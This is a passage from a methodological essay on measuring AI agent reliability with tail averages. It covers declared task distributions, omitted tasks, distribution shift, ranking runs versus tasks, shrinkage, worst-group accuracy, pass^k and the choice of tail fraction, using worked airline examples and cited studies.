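The weights also need correcting when the test includes extra tasks of a rare kind. Lv and colleagues included a minimum number of tasks from rare categories so that they could study them, then defined a second score that weights each category by its share of real sessions. A tail average needs the same correction before the outcomes are ranked. If disruptions are 1% of the airline's requests but 20 of the 200 tasks in its test, the ten worst results are all disruptions, and the uncorrected tail average is 0.5. The correction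 gives each disruption task a weight of 0.05% and each routine task 0.55%, which brings the tail average back to 0.86.

### What the evaluator left out

Suppose a system has a mean score of 0.90 and scores 0.60 on every task in its worst 6%. Its tail average at α = 0.05 is 0.60. If the evaluator forgot a kind of task that makes up 1% of real use, and the system scores 0 on it, the true mean is 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, which is hardly different. But the true worst 5% consists of the forgotten 1% and another 4% at 0.60, so the true tail average is (0.01 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.60) / 0.05 = 0.48.

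The forgotten tasks carry 1% of the weight in the mean but 20% in the tail. If the system had scored 1 on them, forgetting them would have done no harm, because its tail average would still be 0.60. The reweighting guarantee doesn't protect against omissions, because it lets a task become at most twenty times as likely as declared, and an omitted task has a declared probability of zero.

Evaluators also tend to leave out tasks for reasons related to difficulty. Lv and colleagues reduced 76,155 sessions to 281 tasks, keeping a task only if they could rebuild the user's files, remove private information and write a program to check the result. The final set resembled the original sessions in task type, number of user messages and tool use. But tasks involving passwords, private services or unreliable outside resources were more likely to drop out, as they acknowledge, and those things also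 make an agent's work go wrong.

For *K-Bench*, Brueckner and colleagues, who work for the company that runs the platform, ran nine models on 200 randomly drawn sessions. They dropped 22 sessions because at least one model refused the request, which left every model with the same 178 tasks. This was sensible for comparing models, though they acknowledge that the benchmark therefore doesn't cover requests near the limits of what a provider allows. Dropping the sessions would be a serious problem for a tail average, because the missing 11% is more than twice the size of a 5% tail. If a model did badly on all 22, its tail average over the 200 sessions could be close to 0 whatever it scored on the rest. It would be better to keep those sessions and grade each refusal on whether refusing was right.

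A benchmark's label can also hide what the benchmark omits. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) point out that a benchmark labelled "poetry" may not include a single haiku. Their search tool takes a description of a use and finds relevant test items in more than 20 collections of benchmarks. An evaluator could use a tool like this to search for each part of the intended use and see which searches return no test items.

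The written record should make such gaps easy to find. Lv and colleagues publish a card with each version of their benchmark that lists the dates of the logs, the number of tasks removed at each stage, the sampling weights, the share of each category and the known limitations. For a tail average, the most useful addition would be an estimate of how much real use each exclusion represents. A reader could then score the excluded tasks first as 0 and then as 1 to see how far the result might move.

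### Cliff sets

Majumdar argues that careless omissions are only part of the problem, and that even a tiny change in the distribution can invalidate a claim about what a system can do. The argument relies on cliff sets, Majumdar's term for groups of tasks that the system scores too low on and that a small shift can bring into the distribution.

The claim is that a system scores at least θ with probability at least 1 − δ. If the system scores below θ on some task, even one that currently never comes up, we can build a new distribution by giving that task an extra share η of the probability and shrinking the rest to make room. The new distribution is within a total variation distance of η from the old one, but the system scores below θ on it with probability at least η. If η is larger than δ, the claim is false for the new distribution.

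The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that "arbitrarily small" shifts are enough, because it needs a shift larger than δ, the failure rate the claim allows. If the claim allows 5% failures and the system currently fails 2% of the time, the shift has to exceed about 3.1%. Only a system already at the limit can lose its status through an arbitrarily small shift.

The fragility also comes from the sharp pass mark in the kind of claim Majumdar chose. The quantile score has the same weakness. Suppose a system scores 1 on 95% of tasks and 0 on the other 5%. Its quantile score at α = 0.05 is 1, but moving any probability from the good tasks to the bad ones drops it to 0. Its tail average is 0 before and after the shift, because the worst 5% of tasks were already all failures.

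If scores run from 0 to 1, moving a share ε of the probability changes the tail average by at most ε/α. This follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which the tail average is the highest value of q − E[(q − S)⁺]/α over all cutoffs q. For any cutoff between 0 and 1, the shortfall (q − S)⁺ is also between 0 and 1, so moving a share ε of the probability changes its expected value by at most ε and the whole expression by at most ε/α. The highest value of the expression therefore also changes by at most ε/α.

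| Measure | Largest possible change | With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | ε | 0.01 |
| Tail average | ε/α | 0.20 |
| Quantile score | 1 | 1 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 |

The forgotten tasks in the earlier example lowered the tail average by 0.12, within the limit of 0.20.

This answers the argument about arbitrarily small shifts, but it helps little in practice. To guarantee a tail average within 0.1 of the truth at α = 0.05, an evaluator needs a declared distribution within 0.005 of the real one. The closest match that Lv and colleagues measured was at a distance of about 0.27, for which the formula allows a change of 5.4 in a score that cannot exceed 1. Some of that distance comes from extra tasks they deliberately added in rare categories, and weights can correct for it. But their measure compares only the mix of categories, and two sets of tasks with the same mix can differ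 greatly in difficulty.

### Narrow declarations

A developer can raise a tail average without improving the system by declaring its worst tasks out of scope. If disruptions are 10% of the airline's requests, leaving them out raises the agent's mean from 0.905 to 0.95 and its tail average from 0.5 to 0.95. The tail average rises ten times as much as the mean, so a developer scored on it has a stronger incentive to leave out hard tasks.

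A narrow declaration is honest if the product is equally narrow. An airline that sends every disrupted passenger to staff can reasonably test its agent on routine requests alone. Anyone with access to the logs can check whether the product is as narrow as declared by sampling live requests and measuring what share fall outside the declared scope. Evaluators should publish that share next to the score. A tail average of 0.95 is much less impressive if 10% of live requests were out of scope and the agent answered them anyway.

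They should also finalize the declaration before seeing any results. Someone who has read the worst failures can easily think of reasons why those tasks were unrealistic.

It also matters who writes the declaration. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) proposes auditing definitions of artificial general intelligence by asking who wrote them, who gains from them, who certifies that a system meets them, whether outsiders can verify the result and who may revise them. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition from an interested party is less suitable as a public standard, though its source doesn't make it false. The same questions apply well to a declared distribution.

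The developer has the strongest interest in a narrow declaration and usually also has the best data. Williams and colleagues tested how well outsiders could forecast without that data by repeating their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs. That is good enough to catch a badly wrong declaration, but outsiders could easily miss a 1% omission.

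The organisation that will use the system is often better placed than the developer to write the declaration. The airline knows its own customers, suffers much of the harm when the agent fails and has less reason to flatter the developer's product. It may still want to impress its regulator, so an outside auditor should be able to draw a fresh sample from its logs and compare it with the declaration. No single customer can describe the use of a general-purpose chatbot with millions of users, so the developer will probably have to write that declaration, which makes the outside check more important.

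### When use changes after release

Even an accurate declaration can go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more over the life of one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions caused some of this variation, but it is still a reason to take tasks from the most recent logs. Lv and colleagues, however, found that their tasks were at a distance of 0.26 from 11,638 later sessions, about the same as from the original sessions.

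Recent logs can miss conditions that come and go. An airline could also test its agent on requests from its worst month of storms, much as the Basel rules calibrate a bank's losses to its worst twelve months.

The system itself causes some changes, which researchers call performative effects. Credit scoring is a standard example. A lender's model estimates each applicant's risk and automatically approves those below a threshold, so applicants change their behaviour to get under it. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes loosening such a threshold in steps. The lender starts with no automatic approvals, so the model can't make costly mistakes. The lender then collects data, loosens the threshold slightly, waits for applicants to respond and collects data again. Before each step, it adds a safety margin to the estimated loss to allow for how applicants will respond.

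The margin for the mean loss has to grow with the size of the step and with how strongly applicants respond. The margin for the average of the worst share α of losses has to be 1/α times as large, the same factor as in the ε/α limit, so controlling the worst 10% of losses takes ten times the margin. Li and colleagues tested the method on real credit data with simulated responses, and the average of the worst 10% of losses ended up within the intended range. But they had to increase the number of applicants per step from 2,000 to 10,000, and a real lender would have to guess how strongly applicants will respond.

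The same approach would suit an AI agent whose users give it harder work as they come to trust it. The developer could release it to a small group, write a new declaration based on what those users ask it to do, and test it again before giving more people access.

Adversaries are harder to account for because they look for inputs that make a system fail and then send them repeatedly. How often a failure occurs then depends on how much attackers want it, so past frequencies are a poor guide. Reporting ordinary use and attacks separately is usually better than guessing what share of traffic will be hostile.

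A separate attack test may not represent real attacks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The harmful prompts have a textual similarity score of about 0.18 with each other but only about 0.06 with the real queries. As expected, they differ from ordinary traffic, but whether they resemble real attacks is unknown because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

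Another option is to control the tail average while the system is running. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, describe a method that tightens or loosens a safety setting after each outcome. They prove that, over time, the average of the worst share of losses approaches or stays below a chosen target, even if an adversary picks every input. The method needs no declared distribution, but someone must grade every outcome promptly. The guarantee is also slow to take effect. With α = 0.05 and losses between 0 and 1, the proof needs more than a million outcomes to guarantee that the excess over the target is below 0.1. The method may do much better in practice, but it can't be used to decide whether to release the system.

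### Testing against several distributions

An evaluator who is unsure which distribution is right can test against several. The airline might declare one for an ordinary month, with 10% disruptions, and another for a stormy month, with 50%. The agent's mean falls from 0.905 in the ordinary month to 0.725 in the stormy one, but its tail average is 0.5 in both. If a system scores the same on all tasks of a hard kind, the tail average stops changing once that kind's share exceeds α. The evaluator therefore only needs to be sure that disruptions make up more than 5% of tasks. Below 5%, the exact share can change the tail average a lot, as the difference between 0.5 and 0.86 at the start showed.

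One test can cover several distributions. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) show in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* how to draw one shared set of tasks and reweight the results for each candidate distribution. The airline could use a test with 70% routine requests and 30% disruptions. For the ordinary month, each routine result would count 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 times and each disruption 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 times. For the stormy month, the weights would be 0.71 and 1.67.

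The number of tasks needed grows roughly in proportion to 1 + V, where V measures how far the candidates are from the best shared distribution. Here 1 + V is 1.19, so the shared test needs only slightly more tasks than a test for one month. If the candidates had no tasks in common, 1 + V would equal the number of candidates, and sharing would not reduce the number of tasks. Wu and colleagues prove this for means, assuming the evaluator fully knows every candidate distribution. The same reweighting works for tail averages but needs more tasks.

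If the real distribution is a blend of the candidates, its tail average can be lower than that of every candidate, so the lowest candidate figure may not be a safe one to report. The mean of a blend, by contrast, is never lower than the lowest mean among its parts. In the proof about penalty rules, systems C and D each had a tail average of 0.5, but mixing them equally gave 0.375. A single agent that scored like C in ordinary months and like D in stormy ones would likewise have a tail average of 0.375 over an equal mix of the two. An evaluator who thinks the real use might be a mixture should therefore also calculate the tail average for a range of mixtures, which takes no new tests because only the weights change.

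## Choosing what counts as one outcome: a run, a task or a group of tasks

After declaring the distribution, the evaluator has to decide what to rank from worst to best. The simplest unit is a single run, one attempt at one task. But agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with identical instructions. The evaluator could therefore run each task several times and rank the tasks by their average scores, or average over groups of similar tasks and rank the groups. The same system can have very different tail averages depending on this choice.

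### Ranking runs or ranking tasks

When every run either passes or fails, averaging the worst share α of runs adds no information beyond the mean. If a share f of all runs fail, this tail average is 1 − f/α when f is below α and 0 otherwise. It therefore never reverses the order of two systems ranked by their means, and it gives 0 to every system that fails at least a share α of its runs.

Two agents that both succeed on 90% of runs can fail in different ways. A patchy agent always fails on the same 10% of tasks and always passes the rest, while an erratic agent fails one run in ten on every task. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

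The patchy and erratic agents also tie if the evaluator ranks runs and averages the worst 20% (α = 0.2). Each fails 10% of its runs, so each scores 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If the evaluator ranks tasks by success rate instead, the patchy agent still scores 0.5, because half of its worst 20% of tasks always fail and the other half always pass. The erratic agent passes 90% of its runs on every task, so it scores 0.9.

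Averaging before ranking can raise the tail average but never lower it, because it limits the opponent that makes bad outcomes up to 1/α times as likely. An opponent that can reweight single runs can pick out the unlucky attempts at every task. Once runs are averaged by task, it can change only how often each task comes up, so it has to take the lucky attempts along with the unlucky ones.

Ranking by task therefore suits an evaluator who worries that the mix of tasks will change. New users may bring harder tasks, but they don't make the agent more likely to fail at any given task. Ranking by task also suits an evaluator who expects attackers, because an attacker can choose a task and repeat it. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, sent each of 100 harmful prompts to GPT-4o mini many times. They estimated a 0.9 probability that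 the model refuses at least one of those prompts less than 2% of the time. Ranking by run makes more sense for counting harm to individuals, because a passenger whose refund went wrong isn't helped by the nine other attempts that would have worked.

The patchy agent isn't necessarily worse. An operator who can recognise the bad 10% of tasks in advance can send them to staff and use the agent only where it never fails. The operator can't predict the erratic agent's failures this way, but if the user can tell that an attempt has failed, a second attempt raises the chance of success to 99%.

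The evaluator also has to say what stays the same from one run of a task to the next. In *τ-bench* (2024), the customer's underlying request and the database stay the same, and only the wording of the messages varies. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) also varies the simulated customer's personality. Its experiments were small, but on one task the pass rate was 50% with some personalities and 100% with others. The 50% pass rate can end up in the tail if the evaluator treats each combination of request and personality as a separate task, but it is averaged with the 100% if personality varies between runs of one task.

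### How chance makes the tail look worse

An evaluator has to estimate a task's true success rate from a few runs. As Milletarì and Kundu (2026) note in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, tasks with identical true rates will show different observed rates. When the evaluator ranks tasks by observed rate, some land at the bottom by chance, so the tail looks worse than it is. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) describes the opposite case, in which the highest of several noisy averages tends to exceed the highest true value.

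The erratic agent shows how large this bias can be. Its true tail average by task is 0.9 whatever the value of α. With five runs per task, about 59% of tasks pass every time, 33% pass four times, 7.3% pass three times, 0.8% pass twice and 0.05% pass once or never. The worst 10% consists of all the tasks with three passes or fewer, plus some with four passes (1.9% of all tasks), and its average is about 0.62. An evaluator who took 0.62 as the true value would wrongly think that the agent had a weak spot.

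Running each task more often reduces the bias, but slowly:

| Runs per task | Measured average of the worst 10% (true value 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.84 |

With one run per task, ranking tasks is the same as ranking runs. Beyond that, halving the error takes roughly four times as many runs. This is an unfavourable case, because all the tasks are equally hard and chance alone decides their order. The bias shrinks faster if the true rates are spread out smoothly. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) studies a related quantity, the probability that an average lies beyond a threshold, and shows that the leading term of its bias halves when the number of runs doubles.

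Banks have the same problem when they simulate many possible futures and then run further simulations to estimate their portfolio's value in each. According to *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020), too few simulations within each future bias the result, while too few futures make it vary widely. An evaluator with a fixed budget faces the same trade-off between runs per task and number of tasks.

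Kher and colleagues show that a single run can be a poor guide to which tasks are hard. They tested GPT-5.4 mini on 15 simulated household chores. In a single run of each chore, the agent failed four, but it succeeded on two of those four in at least 10 of 15 repeated attempts. They also reduced the number of repeated runs needed by choosing each new run to settle as much of the remaining uncertainty as possible. On two agent benchmarks, this took 43–44% fewer runs than treating every task equally. They were counting the tasks above a chosen pass rate, so the saving may be different for a tail average.

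### Correcting the task scores

Shrinkage pulls each task's observed rate towards a typical value. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) uses a standard formula for this. If a task passes s of n runs, its shrunk rate is

(a + s) / (a + b + n),

where a and b act as imaginary passes and failures added to the real ones. With 18 imaginary passes and 2 failures, a task that passed two of its five runs has a shrunk rate of 20/25 = 0.8 instead of 0.4. This raises the erratic agent's measured tail average from 0.62 to 0.84.

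The same formula would badly overrate the patchy agent. A task that fails all five runs gets a shrunk rate of 18/25 = 0.72, so the tail average of the worst 10% rises from its true value of 0 to 0.72. The evaluator should therefore base the amount of shrinkage on the results. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of the observed rates into real differences between tasks and noise from limited runs. With five runs per task, noise alone should give the erratic agent's observed rates a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 / 5 = 0.018. Their actual variance is also 0.018, so full shrinkage is right. The patchy agent's rates have a variance of 0.09 and no noise, so they need no shrinkage. Evaluators can also shrink different kinds of task separately. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics test that includes both routine calculations and complex proofs.

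Alternatively, the evaluator can rank the tasks on one set of runs and score the worst ones on a fresh set. Bad luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the erratic agent's selected tasks score 0.9 on average. *Valuing Winners* (2026) discusses the same method for choosing the best option in an experiment. Splitting the data removes the bias from choosing a lucky winner, but it leaves less data for each step, and the evaluator may select the wrong option. Swapping the two sets and averaging the results recovers some of the lost precision.

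Selecting the wrong tasks makes the tail look too good. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) notes that a split estimate of a maximum tends to be too low, and for a minimum or a tail it tends to be too high. To illustrate this, the table adds a mixed agent that succeeds 60% of the time on a tenth of its tasks and 90% of the time on the rest. It shows the expected results for α = 0.1 and many tasks, with five runs for ranking and, in the last column, five more for scoring.

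| Agent | True value | Rank and score on the same runs | Shrink with 18 passes and 2 failures | Score on fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Erratic | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

For the mixed agent, only about half of the tasks ranked worst are actually weak, so fresh runs give 0.74. Ideal shrinkage would also give 0.74, because five runs are too few to tell which tasks are weak. On average, the true value always lies between the same-run and fresh-run figures, and reporting both is an easy way to show how much the number of runs matters.

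But a tail average depends only on how many tasks are weak and how weak they are, not on which ones. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) proves that flipping many coins a few times each can reveal the distribution of their biases, even when the bias of each coin remains unknown. Two runs per task are enough to distinguish the two agents with a 90% success rate. The patchy agent passes both runs on 90% of tasks and fails both on 10%. The erratic agent passes both on 81%, fails both on 1% and passes only one on 18%.

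*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) shows that choosing the distribution that makes the results most likely gives an error of order 1/t with t flips per coin. The error is the average distance between the sorted estimated rates and the sorted true rates. The error in the tail average can be up to 1/α times as large, so the guarantee is weak when α is 0.1 and each task has only five runs. Still, this approach estimates the right quantity, unlike shrinking each task's estimate separately.

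### Ranking groups of similar tasks

An evaluator with only one run per task can still rank groups of similar tasks. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) defines the groups by a set of attributes, Z, such as a patient's age and race or the length of a prompt. Each value of Z has an expected loss, which here is 1 minus the expected score. The paper averages this expected loss over the α share of the population where it is highest. The result is the highest average loss of any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the whole and is identifiable from Z alone.

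They don't need a list of groups in advance, which is useful because a weakness may appear only in combinations of attributes. Suppose an airline's agent handles refunds and rebookings in English and Spanish, and each of the four combinations is a quarter of its work. It scores 0.9 on English refunds and Spanish rebookings, and 0.5 on English rebookings and Spanish refunds. Its average is 0.7 in each language and for each type of request, so neither attribute alone shows a problem. With both attributes in Z and α = 0.25, the tail average is 0.5.

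The expected loss for each value of Z is unknown, and many combinations may appear only once in the test. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the tail average in two stages:

1. They set aside part of the data and train a model on the rest to predict each task's loss from Z. Any standard machine-learning method will do.
2. They apply the model to the part they set aside and average the predicted losses over the worst α share, using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

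This would be enough if the predictions were perfect. Since they are not, the method adds a correction, called debiasing. In terms of scores, the corrected estimate is

tail average of the predictions + average of w(Z) × (actual score − predicted score),

where w(Z) is 1/α for tasks that the model places in the worst share and 0 for all others. For example, suppose the evaluator sets aside 500 tasks, and the model predicts an average score of 0.55 for the worst 50. If those 50 tasks actually score 0.62 on average, the correction is 0.07 and the estimate becomes 0.62. Apart from small differences in where the cutoff falls, the corrected estimate is just the actual average score of the tasks that the model expected to go worst. It is the same idea as ranking on one set of runs and scoring on another, except that the ranking comes from other tasks instead of earlier runs of the same task.

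With the correction, small prediction errors have little effect on the estimate, because they mostly swap tasks close to the cutoff, which have similar expected scores. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks, even if the predictions improve more slowly. To avoid wasting data, they divide it into several parts, set each aside in turn and average the results. They also use the predictions to find the smallest α at which the loss is still acceptable.

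Making Z finer can lower the true tail average but never raise it. If Z is the same for every task, there is only one group, and the tail average is the mean. If Z identifies each task, ranking by group becomes ranking by task. Li and colleagues call a Z that contains both the input and the correct answer the most conservative choice. For an agent that varies from run to run, this choice still ranks tasks rather than single runs, though the two are the same for a model that always gives the same output for the same input.

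A finer Z also makes the prediction harder, and a poor model can make a system look robust. If the predictions are no better than random, the tasks the model ranks worst will be a random sample, and the corrected estimate will be close to the overall mean. Before trusting a high tail average, an evaluator should check that the model can predict scores on tasks it hasn't seen. Z should contain only attributes knowable before the run. If it includes the length of the agent's transcript, for example, the ranking may pick out runs that went badly instead of tasks that were hard.

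### Worst-group accuracy

A simpler approach is to list the groups in advance, measure the accuracy for each and report the lowest. Li and colleagues also do this for satellite images, where every model they tested was least accurate on images from Africa. The tail average over the same groups equals the worst group's accuracy if that group makes up at least a share α of the tasks. Otherwise, the tail average also includes part of the next-worst group.

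Worst-group accuracy is easy to explain, and it identifies the group a developer should look at. But the score depends on which groups are listed. In the airline example, someone who listed only languages would report 0.7, which is too high. With a long list, the score is usually too low, because it is the lowest of many noisy figures. If a system has a true accuracy of 0.9 on each of 20 groups and the test has 50 tasks per group, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 0.81 on average. *SureMap* (2024) addresses this with shrinkage designed for small and overlapping groups, on the principle that a group with more data should need less shrinkage.

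Group averages can also hide tasks that got worse. Milletarì and Kundu compared a language model before and after further training on five business scenarios of about 100 tasks each. The mean success rate rose in all five. In banking support, it rose from 0.48 to 0.62, but the measured rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those declines were probably due to chance, since only 46 of the 97 changes in either direction were statistically significant at the 95% level. An evaluator who ranked only the five scenarios would have missed all of the declines.

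### Requiring success every time

Another measure of unreliable agents is pass^k, which *τ-bench* introduced. It is the probability that all of k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Because it averages over every task, it is a mean with a stricter definition of success, and it can rank agents in the opposite order from a tail average:

| Measure | Patchy agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
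| Mean | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tail average by run, α = 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tail average by task, α = 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| pass^8 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, so an agent that always fails a task gets the maximum consistency score on it. Both pass^8 and outcome consistency rank the patchy agent above the erratic one, while the tail average by task ranks them the other way round. Pass^k is the better guide for a company that runs the same payroll job every week and needs it to work every time. The tail average is better for finding out whether some tasks are much less likely to succeed than others.

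Chance also affects the two measures differently. The obvious estimate of pass^k raises the observed success rate to the power k, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this is too high on average. *τ-bench* avoids the bias by calculating the share of all possible sets of k observed runs that contain only successes. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, an agent passes 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contains no failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, compared with 17% from the obvious method.

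Published figures for pass^k sometimes reveal a tail. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, the best model, Kimi-K3, had an average success rate of 73.8% over three attempts per task. It passed all three attempts on 58.8% of tasks and at least one on 87.6%. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all three on about 40% and failed all three on about 2%. It failed all three on 12.4%, so some tasks must be much harder for it than the rest. Its measured tail average by task at α = 0.1 is 0. With only three attempts per task, this doesn't mean that it could never solve those tasks.

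*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends a similar check, which compares the observed pass^k with the mean success rate raised to the power k. A large gap suggests that the runs share some hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task. The gap doesn't identify the tasks responsible, so *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds statistical tests that compare repeated runs of each task under different settings.

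### Grading failures by severity

Pass/fail scoring is appropriate when an almost correct result is no more useful than a wrong one. *E-Bench* gives no partial credit because its tasks require exact changes to a product's data. Partial credit could be misleading there, because an agent that cancels a customer's old booking but fails to make the new one has completed half the steps and left the customer worse off. Graded scores are better when an incomplete result, such as a report with one missing figure, is still useful, or when some failures do much more harm than others.

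Rabanser and colleagues weight violations of an agent's rules by severity, at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. A run with several violations gets the weight of the worst one. Subtracting that weight from 1 gives each run a score that an evaluator can rank. Suppose one agent commits a low-severity violation in 10% of runs, and another commits a high-severity violation in 2.5%. Both have a mean score of 0.975, and both would also get 0.975 on Rabanser and colleagues' overall safety score. At α = 0.05, the tail average by run is 0.75 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second.

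The result depends heavily on the weights. These treat four low-severity violations as equal to one high-severity violation, which is far too lenient if the high-severity violation is deleting a database. Grading severity also adds less than it seems to when violations are rare. Bourigault and colleagues proved that if imperfect results are less common than α, the tail average is just a rescaled mean, however finely the evaluator grades them.

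Severity also affects the choice of unit. If an agent deletes the database in one run out of ten and does the task perfectly in the other nine, the task's average score is 0.9, the same as if every run had a small flaw. Good runs don't make up for irreversible harm in a bad one, so when such harm is possible, the evaluator should score each run by severity and rank the individual runs.

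## Choosing the tail fraction

After fixing the unit of outcome, the evaluator has to choose α, the fraction of all outcomes, starting from the worst, to average. Two invented systems show what can happen between the mean (α = 1) and the worst case (α near 0). System E scores 0.2 on 5% of its tasks and 0.9 on the rest. System F scores 0.6 on 20% of its tasks and 1.0 on the rest.

| α | Tail average of E | Tail average of F | Largest factor by which an outcome may become more likely (1/α) | Outcomes in the tail of a 200-task test |
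|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.92 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.60 | 5 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 100 | 2 |

A smaller α guards against larger changes in the task mix but leaves fewer results to average. The choice of α can also change which system looks better. F has the higher mean, but E leads when α is between about 0.12 and 0.45, and F leads again below about 0.12. E fails badly on a few tasks and F fails moderately on many, so the better choice depends on which kind of failure worries the operator more.

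Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that a universal value of α is unlikely to exist, because applications and users differ in how much caution they need. An evaluator can still have good reasons for choosing a particular value.

### Starting from a group or a change in the task mix

An evaluator can choose the tail fraction α by deciding how small a group to protect. Any group that makes up at least α of the tasks has an average score no lower than the tail average. Li and colleagues apply this to Warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between patients. To protect patients aged 50 or over of every race, they set α to 5%, the share of the smallest such group in their data. An evaluator with no particular group in mind could aim for good results in every group above a certain size, such as 20%.

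This rule is easy to explain to the people affected, but it doesn't protect groups smaller than α. If all of E's weak tasks came from one group of users, that group would score 0.2 even though the tail average at α = 0.2 was 0.725. The rule can also be too strict. The worst 5% of tasks may have nothing in common, and then every real group of that size scores higher than the tail average.

The evaluator can also choose α by setting 1/α to the largest factor by which a task's share might grow that the system should withstand. The airline's agent scores 0.95 on routine requests and 0.5 on disruptions, which rise from 10% of requests in an ordinary month to 50% in a stormy one. This is a fivefold increase, so α should be 0.2. The tail average for the ordinary month is then (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95) / 0.2 = 0.725, which equals the agent's mean in the stormy month. At α = 0.05, the tail average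 would be 0.5, the agent's mean if every request were about a disruption, which few airlines need to plan for.

This makes α depend on a forecast, which the airline can check against its own records. The forecast is harder for rare tasks, because a small absolute increase in their share can multiply it many times. If a faulty web page raises one kind of complaint from 0.1% of requests to 5%, the factor is 50 and α would have to be 0.02. The same factor would then apply to every other kind of task, even those whose share hardly ever changes, so the result would be pessimistic.

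### Test size, capacity and custom

The size of the test limits how small α can usefully be. *OR-License* (2026), a test of AI agents on planning problems, includes a task that asks for a plan with a low average loss over the worst 20% of cases. The task has four equally likely scenarios, so the worst 20% lies within the worst scenario, and the tail average equals the largest loss. *OR-License* notes this and accepts either calculation. *StepCOPS* (2026), a method for choosing among language-model policies, needs far more data because it gives a statistical guarantee for the tail of the policy it picks. *StepCOPS* concludes that tens of recorded runs cannot support a useful guarantee about the worst 10% when there are many candidate policies.

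If the tail contains too few outcomes, selecting on it can produce a higher tail loss than selecting on the mean. In *CVaR-RMD*, Cui and Niu (2026) had GPT-4o write programs for packing, delivery routing and factory scheduling, and repeatedly kept the ones with the lowest average loss over their worst 10% of runs. Each round had 64 test cases, so the tail contained about six. They stored results across rounds until each program they kept had at least 512 results, about 51 of them in the tail. The final programs had an average tail loss of 9.50. Without the stored results, it was 10.22, worse than the 10.06 from selecting on the mean.

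However, the number of outcomes is a poor reason to choose a particular α. An evaluator who needs α = 0.02 and has 200 tasks should run more tasks or report that 200 are too few. Raising α to 0.2 would measure performance on the worst 20% of the distribution instead of the worst 2%.

Operators can also base the tail fraction on the number of failures they can repair. Suppose a travel agency's agent makes 40 bookings a week and the manager has time to repair two. At α = 0.05, the tail contains two bookings a week on average, so the tail average indicates how much work those repairs will take. But if the manager reliably finds and fixes the worst two, the customers' results depend on the other 38. The quantile score is then more useful, because at least 95% of bookings score at or above it.

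Liu and colleagues suggest a small α for medical advice, legal assistance and disaster management, and a larger one for casual conversation or creative writing, where too much caution makes a model less helpful. This is sensible up to a point, but α only controls how much rare failures count, so the scoring rule should account for how serious they are.

The last option is to copy what others do. The Basel rules use 2.5%, Wen et al. and Cui and Niu use 10%, and Zhang et al. and *OR-License* use 20%. A shared convention makes results comparable and gives a developer less room to pick a flattering value. But these conventions differ by a factor of eight, and E and F swap ranks between 10% and 20%. There is also little reason to use the 2.5% figure for AI, since it matches the banks' older rule only when losses follow a normal distribution.

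The rules often give different values of α. The airline might choose α = 0.2 because of storms, but wheelchair users might make only 2% of its requests, which is about four tasks in its 200-task test. The airline would do better to report the tail average at 0.2 and test a larger sample of wheelchair users' requests separately than to choose a value in between that suits neither purpose.

### Turning the question round

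An evaluator who can't settle on α may still know what average score is unacceptable. Li and colleagues therefore propose fixing the highest acceptable loss and finding the smallest tail fraction, α*, at which the system stays within that limit. They call this a certificate of robustness. For scores, α* is the smallest α at which the tail average is at least a required level c.

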